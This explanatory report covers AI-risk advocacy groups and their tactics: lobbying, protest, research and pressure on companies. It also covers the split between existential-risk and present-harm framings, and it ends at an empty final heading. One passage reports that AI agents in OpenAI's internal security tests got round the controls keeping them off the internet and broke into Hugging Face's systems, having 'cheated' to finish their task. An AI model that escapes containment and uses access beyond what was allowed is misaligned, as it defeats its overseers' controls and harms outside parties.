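# Advocacy on AI risk: mixing tactics, and linking present harms to existential risk

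## The groups, their methods and the terms of the debate

Advocacy on AI risk comes from campaign groups, researchers and private citizens who want companies to develop artificial intelligence more slowly or governments to regulate it more strictly. Until about 2023, most of this work happened out of public view, in research institutes, government offices and the AI companies themselves. Since then it has spread to street marches, hunger strikes, petitions, briefings for members of parliament and local fights over data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

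Advocates disagree about whether quiet lobbying or public protest does more, and whether groups that use one hinder groups that use the other. They also disagree about what to warn the public of. Some warn of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control over the future. Others warn of present harms, which are happening now or are close, such as lost jobs, biased decisions, harm to children, and data centres' use of land and water. Some want to warn of both, and it is an open question whether that attracts more people or puts them off.

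Groups with the same message can use different methods. ControlAI and Stop AI both campaign against AI systems that could escape human control, but ControlAI's staff brief politicians, while Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of an AI company.

### The groups

The demand for a pause goes back to an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. The laboratories did not pause. Open letters remain the institute's best-known method, but it also gives money, and Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, names it as PauseAI's largest single funder.

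PauseAI took its name from that letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its goal, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, is to pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) "until we can prove it's safe" and to keep it under democratic control. Its volunteers march, hand out leaflets and lobby, and PauseAI forbids them to break the law. By October 2026 it had member groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report.

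PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on animal welfare. On the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, she says its goal is an international treaty to pause frontier development until representative oversight is in place. PauseAI US usually trains voters to lobby their own representatives, and it reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. The international network has since publicly withdrawn its endorsement. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it partly explained the decision by saying of people who work on AI, "We do not attack their character". Elmore has often judged such people harshly in public.

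Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the founders of Stop AI, had both been active in PauseAI but wanted to practise civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out", and they started Stop AI in 2024. The group grew from a "No AGI" hashtag, referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of what a human mind can. In February 2025 police arrested three members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for locking the same company's doors, and International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Stop AI removed both founders in 2025. Its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence, and they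 joined PauseAI in condemning an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026.

ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up. Its staff write to members of parliament, mostly without an introduction, to request a meeting, and then ask for a signature. The group organises no demonstrations. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 British signatories, 32 of them from the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The signatories support more than a pause, as ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international regime, with verification, to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

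Pull the Plug is the newest of the national groups. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group favours direct action, meaning disrupting an event or a site in person. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, a few of whom had burst into a technology-industry dinner with a banner. Three much larger organisations, Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK, supported its march to Downing Street on 5 December 2026, as Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

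Groups opposed to planned data centres joined that march too. They are local and have no common founder or founding date, but Transformer cites a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks them, of a "sharp escalation" in the second quarter of 2025. They usually ask for a particular data centre to be stopped, or for its owner to account for the power and water it will use. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a hundred-year-old charity best known for defending green belt land, has supporters who study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests. Its list of supporters has grown from 400 to 4,000. Developers plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland.

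AI ethics and labour groups predate all of these protests. They include research bodies such as the AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, and established organisations for which AI is one concern among several. The signatories of a joint statement on the institute's site include Color Of Change, a racial justice group, the Consumer Federation of America, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and the Climate Justice Alliance. These groups want rules on what AI already does to workers, consumers and minorities, and they pursue them mostly through research, lobbying and the courts. Unions can also bargain, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI in their trade.

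### Insiders and outsiders

Insider advocacy means seeking change from within or near institutions, through lobbying, expert advice, or a job in government or at an AI company. For years, people worried about existential risk relied almost entirely on this approach, with some success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates inside regulatory bodies with championing testing and transparency requirements that went into the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and safety researchers inside AI companies with securing computing power for their work. Outsider advocacy means applying public pressure through protests, petitions, boycotts and campaigns aimed at voters. In 2025, for example, Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

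The labels "insider" and "outsider" fit methods better than groups. ControlAI's meetings with parliamentarians are insider work, but its staff get them by contacting parliamentarians without an introduction. The group also advertises to the public, and in 2023 it hired a blimp to fly over the British government's AI Safety Summit. PauseAI US spends much of its effort teaching outsiders to lobby.

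A movement has tactical diversity when its groups use different methods or one group uses several. AI advocacy has it, with marches in London, briefings in Westminster, information requests in Scotland and a strike in Hollywood. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that such variety was one of the main lessons of the climate movement, where some campaigners worked on public opinion while others bought shares in energy companies or helped elect green candidates. She qualified this by saying that the climate groups agreed on an overall goal. It is much less clear whether AI groups could agree on one.

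### Concern, action and framing

Polls usually measure what people think about AI, not its salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. In the latest survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. To measure salience rather than agreement, a pollster would have to ask whether the same people put AI above rent or hospital waiting times when they decide how to vote, and the results could be very different.

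Mobilisation is the step from concern to action, such as signing, donating, writing to a representative, voting or marching. The Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted follows Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who grew increasingly alarmed about AI over the summer of 2026 but had never taken direct action. She mobilised when she joined Pull the Plug and filmed two other members unfurling their banner at the industry dinner. The group has 300 members, which gives some idea of how few worried people take that step.

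Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, which affects what kind of problem it appears to be. For example, a campaigner can present a planned data centre as a threat to farmland, a drain on the power grid, a symbol of corporate power, or the hardware on which someone will train a superintelligence. The choice affects who can act on the problem, because a planning committee can do something about farmland, while only governments acting together could do much about superintelligence.

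In a 1986 paper on how movements recruit, the sociologist David Snow and colleagues used the term "frame bridging" for linking two frames that are compatible in outlook but not yet connected. It can connect two organisations, or an organisation and people who share its complaint but have never heard from it. An AI campaigner could use frame bridging by telling parents who are angry about a chatbot's effect on their child that a company unable to control a chatbot today will not control a far stronger system later. A speaker did something similar outside Meta's London offices in February 2026, on a march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised together. The speaker recalled the failings of social media, then asked the crowd whether it trusted the same companies with its jobs, data and children.

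Snow and colleagues' definition applies only to frames that are already compatible. Campaigners on existential risk and campaigners on present harms have argued for years about whether their frames are compatible.

### A split older than the protests

Transformer, reporting on the February march, divided campaigners into a safety camp, worried about threats to humanity's existence, and an ethics camp, worried about immediate harms. The two camps have separate origins. Concern about existential risk developed among philosophers and computer scientists, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a landmark. The cause drew people and money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of those people took jobs at AI companies, hoping to make the technology safer.

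The ethics camp came largely from civil-rights work and research on discrimination. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. People who start from findings like these focus on who sells such systems and who is harmed by their mistakes, so they can see a safety researcher employed by an AI company as part of the problem.

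The dispute over whether to focus on present harms or existential risk was already public when PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023. Within days of the Future of Life Institute's letter that March, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that it dwelt on imagined future dangers and overlooked the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power already under way. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?*, found civil society still small and divided along the same line. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch calls the two interests "historically opposed" in the same passage in which it celebrates the joint march, which drew around 300 people and gave the two organisations equal representation.

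The camps overlap. Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of the harshest critics of effective altruism, has been a prominent supporter of Stop AI, as Transformer noted. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction, has published a long criticism of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the main funder of AI safety work. Part of the dispute is about closeness to the AI companies and the money around them, and on that issue some of the people who most fear extinction sound much like the ethics camp. Lurken, whose group concentrates on existing harms, told Transformer that "there's good points on both sides" and that nobody has to choose.

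### Two events of 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the popular description of the agents as rogue and said the system had cheated to do what its developers asked.

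Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Sign-ups at PauseAI rose after both events.

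## How advocates use lobbying, protest, research and pressure on companies

Each of these methods targets people with different things to lose. A backbench member of parliament can sign a statement about AI at almost no risk. A minister who turned that statement into law would have to answer for any investment the country lost, and a company that paused development on its own would lose customers to its rivals. A campaign's results therefore depend a good deal on whom it asks and how much it asks for.

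### Lobbying lawmakers

ControlAI's work in Westminster is the best-documented lobbying campaign on existential risk. It began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed its statement after a briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but these brought in only an estimated five to ten of the 125 signatures.

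The statement is milder than ControlAI's own goal, which is a ban. It cites scientists and the heads of AI companies who have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and it praises specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine. According to the wording on ControlAI's site, superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The only request is that Britain introduce the "binding regulation" it has already promised for the most powerful systems. A politician can agree with all of this and still want more AI. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, said that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI.

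*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* ranks the campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics. Its two authors declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. One comparison is with Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and has signed up about 45 MPs and peers a year since 2020. ControlAI has signed up about 70 a year in Westminster, or 94 a year including members of the devolved legislatures. Even the lower rate is fast, particularly for a subject that few MPs had heard of.

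The campaign has found it harder to get laws than signatures. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer set out ControlAI's proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

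Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill, again drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. It would create criminal offences, restrict the precursors of superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without government support. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to ask for that support, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. However, it said it was exploring narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

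The gap between backbenchers and ministers may exist partly because ControlAI has mostly talked to people who can ask questions and table amendments, while the industry has mostly talked to people who can make decisions. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, while all the organisations from outside the industry had 28 combined.

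Burnham has since moved towards the campaign's view of the danger, if not its remedy. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that human control over it would be the main goal of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The September letter had asked him to use that presidency to pursue an international agreement. But by the time he spoke, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and either event could have persuaded him without any lobbying. ControlAI can fairly claim that dozens of parliamentarians had taken a position before those events.

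### What became of the early insider gains

Advocates had won larger gains by quieter means in 2023 and 2024, with mixed results since. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set transparency rules for AI developers. Presidents can issue and cancel executive orders without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump cancelled this one. A later Trump order rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But in December 2026 a White House task force took a step toward oversight, giving the leading developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

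Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has lasted better. It has continued under two changes of prime minister, and its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year. It recruited technical staff from the leading AI companies to test their models, and other countries copied it. Three years after insiders put the institute in place, Prime Minister Burnham trusted its view enough to repeat it to MPs, warning them that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them.

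The European Union's AI Act, which includes the testing and transparency requirements that insiders had pushed for, falls somewhere between the two. Transformer warned in late 2025 that the EU was about to weaken and delay the law. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The rest of the law still has some force. In November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

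### Money in elections

Advocates can use briefings to give politicians reasons to act, or election funds to threaten their seats. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political funds that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to support candidates who shared its pro-AI agenda and oppose those who did not.

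Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic, an AI company, so the industry is not all on one side. A member of PauseAI or Stop AI might well regard that funding with suspicion. Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

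The two funds fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI regulation law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. His defeat may have frightened other legislators away from the subject, if that was the aim, but Bores told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

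The funds' win rates are a poor guide to their influence. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money there did more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The $4.8 million was spent late in a South Carolina Senate race and did not prevent Graham's defeat.

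### Protest

Protesters outside an AI company's office cannot pass a law or stop a training run, so they have to influence someone who can. Michael Trazzi, who organises the "Stop the AI Race" marches in San Francisco, chose to focus on the companies' own staff.

The first march took place on 21 March 2026 and drew about 200 people. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history, and earlier protests had drawn closer to 25. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to the crowd outside Anthropic's headquarters. Several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, though most marchers seemed more worried about AI taking over the world.

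The marchers asked each company to promise to pause if all the others did. Trazzi wanted a request that employees and even executives could support, and had in mind people who had joined Anthropic because they expected it to develop AI responsibly. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he told Understanding AI. The condition also removes a company's usual objection that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. The request doesn't specify what a pause would involve or who would check it. Leaving those details open helped to bring a larger crowd together, but they would matter a great deal if anyone accepted.

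In July, more than 200 people marched between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nearly the same turnout as four months earlier. Trazzi's organisation had expanded its demand and now wanted an international agreement, including China, to temporarily halt the development of more powerful models. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that people could keep using existing systems under this proposal, while researchers would move to narrower applications and safety. Companies can't grant an international agreement, so the march was now also addressed to governments. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher who marched, thought that demonstrations might not be enough by themselves but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

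Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September. The call came after Coxon's resignation, and two marches of 200 people probably contributed little to it. Miotti was unimpressed by the call because slower progress would still lead to superintelligence.

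Trazzi had developed his approach in September 2025, during his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He and a second striker, Denys Sheremet, asked the company to promise to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to do the same. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI also went on hunger strike outside an AI company that month, according to Transformer. Accounts differ on how long the London strike lasted. Transformer reports that Trazzi fasted for a week, while Understanding AI reports that the pair were outside the office for two and a half weeks. Both men stopped for health reasons before Google had agreed to anything.

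Trazzi's hunger strike was inspired partly by Gandhi's fasts. He had also been to a small, short PauseAI protest and did not think a company would notice it. "You pressure them by getting some immediate attention," he told Transformer, "by coming every day, by actually being annoying." A hunger strike needs only one or two people, which suited a movement that could not yet draw large crowds. He also said that support from Google employees had been crucial.

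He counts the strike as a success. The press covered it widely, and four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company took part. This was nearly the question the strikers had posed, and Hassabis answered, "I think so." But his answer committed him to nothing unless all his competitors paused too, and nobody knows what he would have said without the strike. The answer is mostly useful to later campaigners, who can quote it to him and his staff.

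### Research

Other campaigners depend heavily on research, though it puts no pressure on anyone until somebody uses it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. Lobbyists can now tell sceptical MPs that the people building the technology share the worry, and ControlAI's parliamentary statement opens with that point. The 2023 statement made no demands of AI companies, which is presumably why their leaders were willing to sign it. An open letter in October 2025 went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

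Advocates use polls to persuade politicians, who stand to gain or lose votes. Rob Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow development, and that the figure for Republicans is almost as high. He also cites a finding that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. PauseAI US has built its strategy on numbers like these. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that a pause was already popular and that "it's our job to tap into that popularity". A senator can infer from the polls that a vote for regulation would be safe, but not whether anyone would punish a vote against it, because the polls do not measure how much the issue matters to voters.

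Other researchers check whether companies do what they have promised. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the leading companies from their public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very powerful systems under control. A bad grade carries no direct penalty, but it may embarrass the company in front of its staff, recruits and the officials deciding whether to trust voluntary promises, and it gives protesters a specific complaint.

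### Pressure on companies

Employees may have the most power over an AI company. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. By June Google had said it would not renew the contract and had published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

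*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) attributes this to bargaining power, which is greater the more a side can harm the other by refusing to agree. Skilled AI researchers were scarce. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and a company that lost them could not easily replace them or operate with the few staff who remained. Academics had similar bargaining power. When 50 researchers announced in April 2018 that they would boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its work with an arms company, KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

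Google's customers also helped. Belfield points out that a company that sells to the public has to care what the public thinks of it, and contrasts Google with Palantir, a data company that depends on a few large clients. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept them quiet even after they left.

The power that Belfield describes would shrink if universities trained enough new researchers to meet demand, or if the newcomers did not share the older researchers' sense of responsibility. It would also shrink if AI systems did the researchers' work, because companies would then have less to fear from a walkout. Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that the prospect of AI building new models without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

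Even at its height, staff pressure won individual decisions but not lasting control. Months after the Maven letter, Google employees discovered that the company was building a censored search engine for China, so they had to organise again. Two of them called the process "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. A union contract is harder to rewrite than company principles. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

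Some advocates would rather copy the animal welfare movement, in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US used to work. Since about 2015, groups such as The Humane League have persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The groups usually begin with a private request. If the company refuses, they turn to advertisements, protests and complaints on social media, and stop as soon as it agrees. Then they move on to the next company, which has seen what happened to the last. The method works because bad publicity could cost a retailer much more than the small extra cost of cage-free eggs.

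A pause would halt an AI company's main business, so it has more to lose than a supermarket that changes its eggs and goes on selling everything else. AI companies also earn much of their money from business customers, who care less about pickets than shoppers do. There are only a handful of leading developers, so campaigners cannot start with an easy target and count on the rest to follow. A pause would also be harder to verify than a cage-free pledge, because nobody outside a company can easily see what it is training. The egg campaigns are a better guide for small demands, such as publishing test results or letting outsiders examine a model before its release.

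### Combining the methods

In 2025 PauseAI's British branch campaigned for a small demand of this kind, using all four methods. The campaign grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks of their most powerful models and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without the safety report that normally accompanies a release. It published a short report in April, with little about outside testing.

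PauseAI compared the release with the promise and concluded that Google had broken its word. On 30 June about 60 people gathered outside DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company, with a judge and jury. The organisers had considered how the company's staff would react, and a conscientious employee can share a complaint about a broken promise. Volunteers also took the complaint to parliament. At the end of August PauseAI published an open letter to Google signed by 60 British parliamentarians, and TIME magazine reported on it.

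Google did not admit fault. It said that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers. But when it launched its next major model, Gemini 3, that November, it announced that the institute had received early access. Google may have planned this all along. Even so, this is closer to a measurable result than anything the demand for a pause has produced. The MPs had a specific complaint to sign only because someone had checked Google's conduct against its written promise.

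Friends of the Earth ran a much larger campaign on climate change, the Big Ask, which began in May 2005 and sought a British law that would bind the government to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition, and 412 MPs, 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion of support. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and the bill became law in November 2008. Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, so the campaign started from a much stronger position than AI advocates have now.

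Having many supporters would not have been enough on its own. Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters for its Climate Vote project, which began in 2023, but its supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates. Supporters of the Big Ask, by contrast, joined to write to an MP, and the MP had a specific motion to sign.

Sociologists have looked for the same effect across whole movements. Agnone, in *Amplifying Public Opinion* (2007), compared environmental protests, opinion polls and federal laws in the United States between 1960 and 1998. Public opinion had a stronger effect on Congress when there was more protest, probably because legislators could see from the protests that voters cared about the issue as well as having a view on it. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, in *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (2010),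 also treat a tactic's effect as depending on political conditions and on the other tactics in use.

Olzak and Ryo studied American civil-rights organisations in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (2007) and found that favourable policy was more likely when the movement used a wider range of tactics. Such studies cannot rule out that movements that are already winning attract more kinds of group. They also concern movements with millions of sympathisers and decades to work, whereas the San Francisco marches drew 200 people, many of whom expect to have only a few years.

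## Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Polls are favourable but only a few hundred people have marched, and campaigners on existential risk disagree about whether to try to recruit the public at all. Supporters of a mass movement think politicians will not take on the AI industry until organised voters press them to. Opponents think its members would soon want something other than safety, and that the movement would make safety experts lose the trust they have earned.

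Both sides accept that quiet persuasion has become harder. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about the politics of AI, is a prominent opponent of a mass movement, but he also thinks quiet persuasion no longer works. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, which he published in February 2025, attributes its early success to timing. In 2023 politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed any expert who could explain it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly before he set up the country's AI institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Two years later politicians believed they understood AI, and an aide could quickly find out which experts had supported which bills. Safety rules polled well, but safety did not appear among the issues people told pollsters they would put first.

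### The case for organising voters

PauseAI made its fullest argument for a movement in a 2026 fundraising appeal. It described an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean opposing an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her constituents has written to her about AI. If they had been writing for six months, she could have defended acting to her colleagues. PauseAI says it met this problem in February 2026, when a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told its Brussels conference that she agreed with its position but needed more public support.

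The letters do not have to be well argued, because expert briefers can supply the argument. The letters show politicians that voters care enough to remember the subject at the next election. PauseAI draws here on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* offers a different diagnosis, estimating that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If that is the main obstacle, more briefings would remove it without a movement. ControlAI's record in Westminster partly supports each diagnosis, since its briefings won signatures but not the government's backing for its bill.

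Events in Washington in 2026 complicated PauseAI's case for public pressure. The Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI alone, suddenly intervened after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how useful AI could be for cyberattacks. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview with Leicht, describes this as officials acting out of alarm, without any public campaign. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, has since conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never move without organised voters. His narrower claim is that an international pause needs public pressure, because it would restrain both a powerful industry and governments' own ambitions for years. Without that pressure, he argues, one leader can reverse another's policy as quickly as it was made. Trump, for example, cancelled Biden's executive order.

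Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued for outsider advocacy in 2023, drawing on her experience in animal welfare. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated when the meat company Tyson Foods invested in a start-up growing meat from cells, while The Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Elmore thinks The Humane League's pressure made it easier for the Good Food Institute to be heard. She also thinks insiders confuse the public, because most people find it odd that someone would help build a dangerous technology to protect them from it.

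Other supporters of a movement see little reason for safety advocates to keep their demands modest, since the industry has opposed modest ones too. They point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill backed by safety advocates that would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, submit to yearly audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. Leading AI companies fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

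### Five conditions for a movement

Social Change Lab's 2025 report described most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", according to Transformer. Its researchers thought social movements might suit AI well because the technology develops fast and affects so many parts of life. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* listed five conditions that the lab believes decide whether a movement takes off, and found that AI fell short on all five, though several have since changed.

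The first is a grievance that people feel is serious and shared. In 2025 most people enjoyed ChatGPT more than they feared it, and those with complaints had little in common. Hollywood actors objected to studios copying their likenesses, while activists in several cities rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Data centres have since given people in many places the same complaint. In a Gallup survey of May 2026, cited by Platformer, 71% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. The number of organised groups fighting them had doubled to 833. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets these fights partly as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life.

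Movements also need a trigger event, as the anti-nuclear movement had in Chernobyl. The lab imagined an autonomous weapon going wrong, a disaster in a hospital or sudden mass unemployment. The actual events were the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, neither of which killed anyone. Sign-ups at PauseAI rose, but the lab had warned that a trigger amplifies a movement that already exists, and in 2026 the movement was small.

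Leaders have been harder to find. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, warned of human extinction, but news coverage moved on to other subjects. The closest to a national figure in America is Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Nate Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2026. Sanders can draw a crowd, but his prominence is likely to worry people who want to keep the subject out of party politics.

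Money is also short. Rogers and colleagues put civic work on AI safety at less than 0.1% of global AI funding. PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, when it announced that it had enough to last until October. A further donation funded about two more months. The super PACs that favour regulation have spent far more, but on elections, and campaign advertisements don't build local groups.

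The last condition is a political system open to change. The lab thought governments' growing impatience with technology companies created an opening, but that the industry's lobbying was a large obstacle. Both have since grown: Prime Minister Burnham now wants human control of AI on the G20's agenda, and the industry has built election funds that barely existed when the lab was writing.

### Can a movement keep a useful demand?

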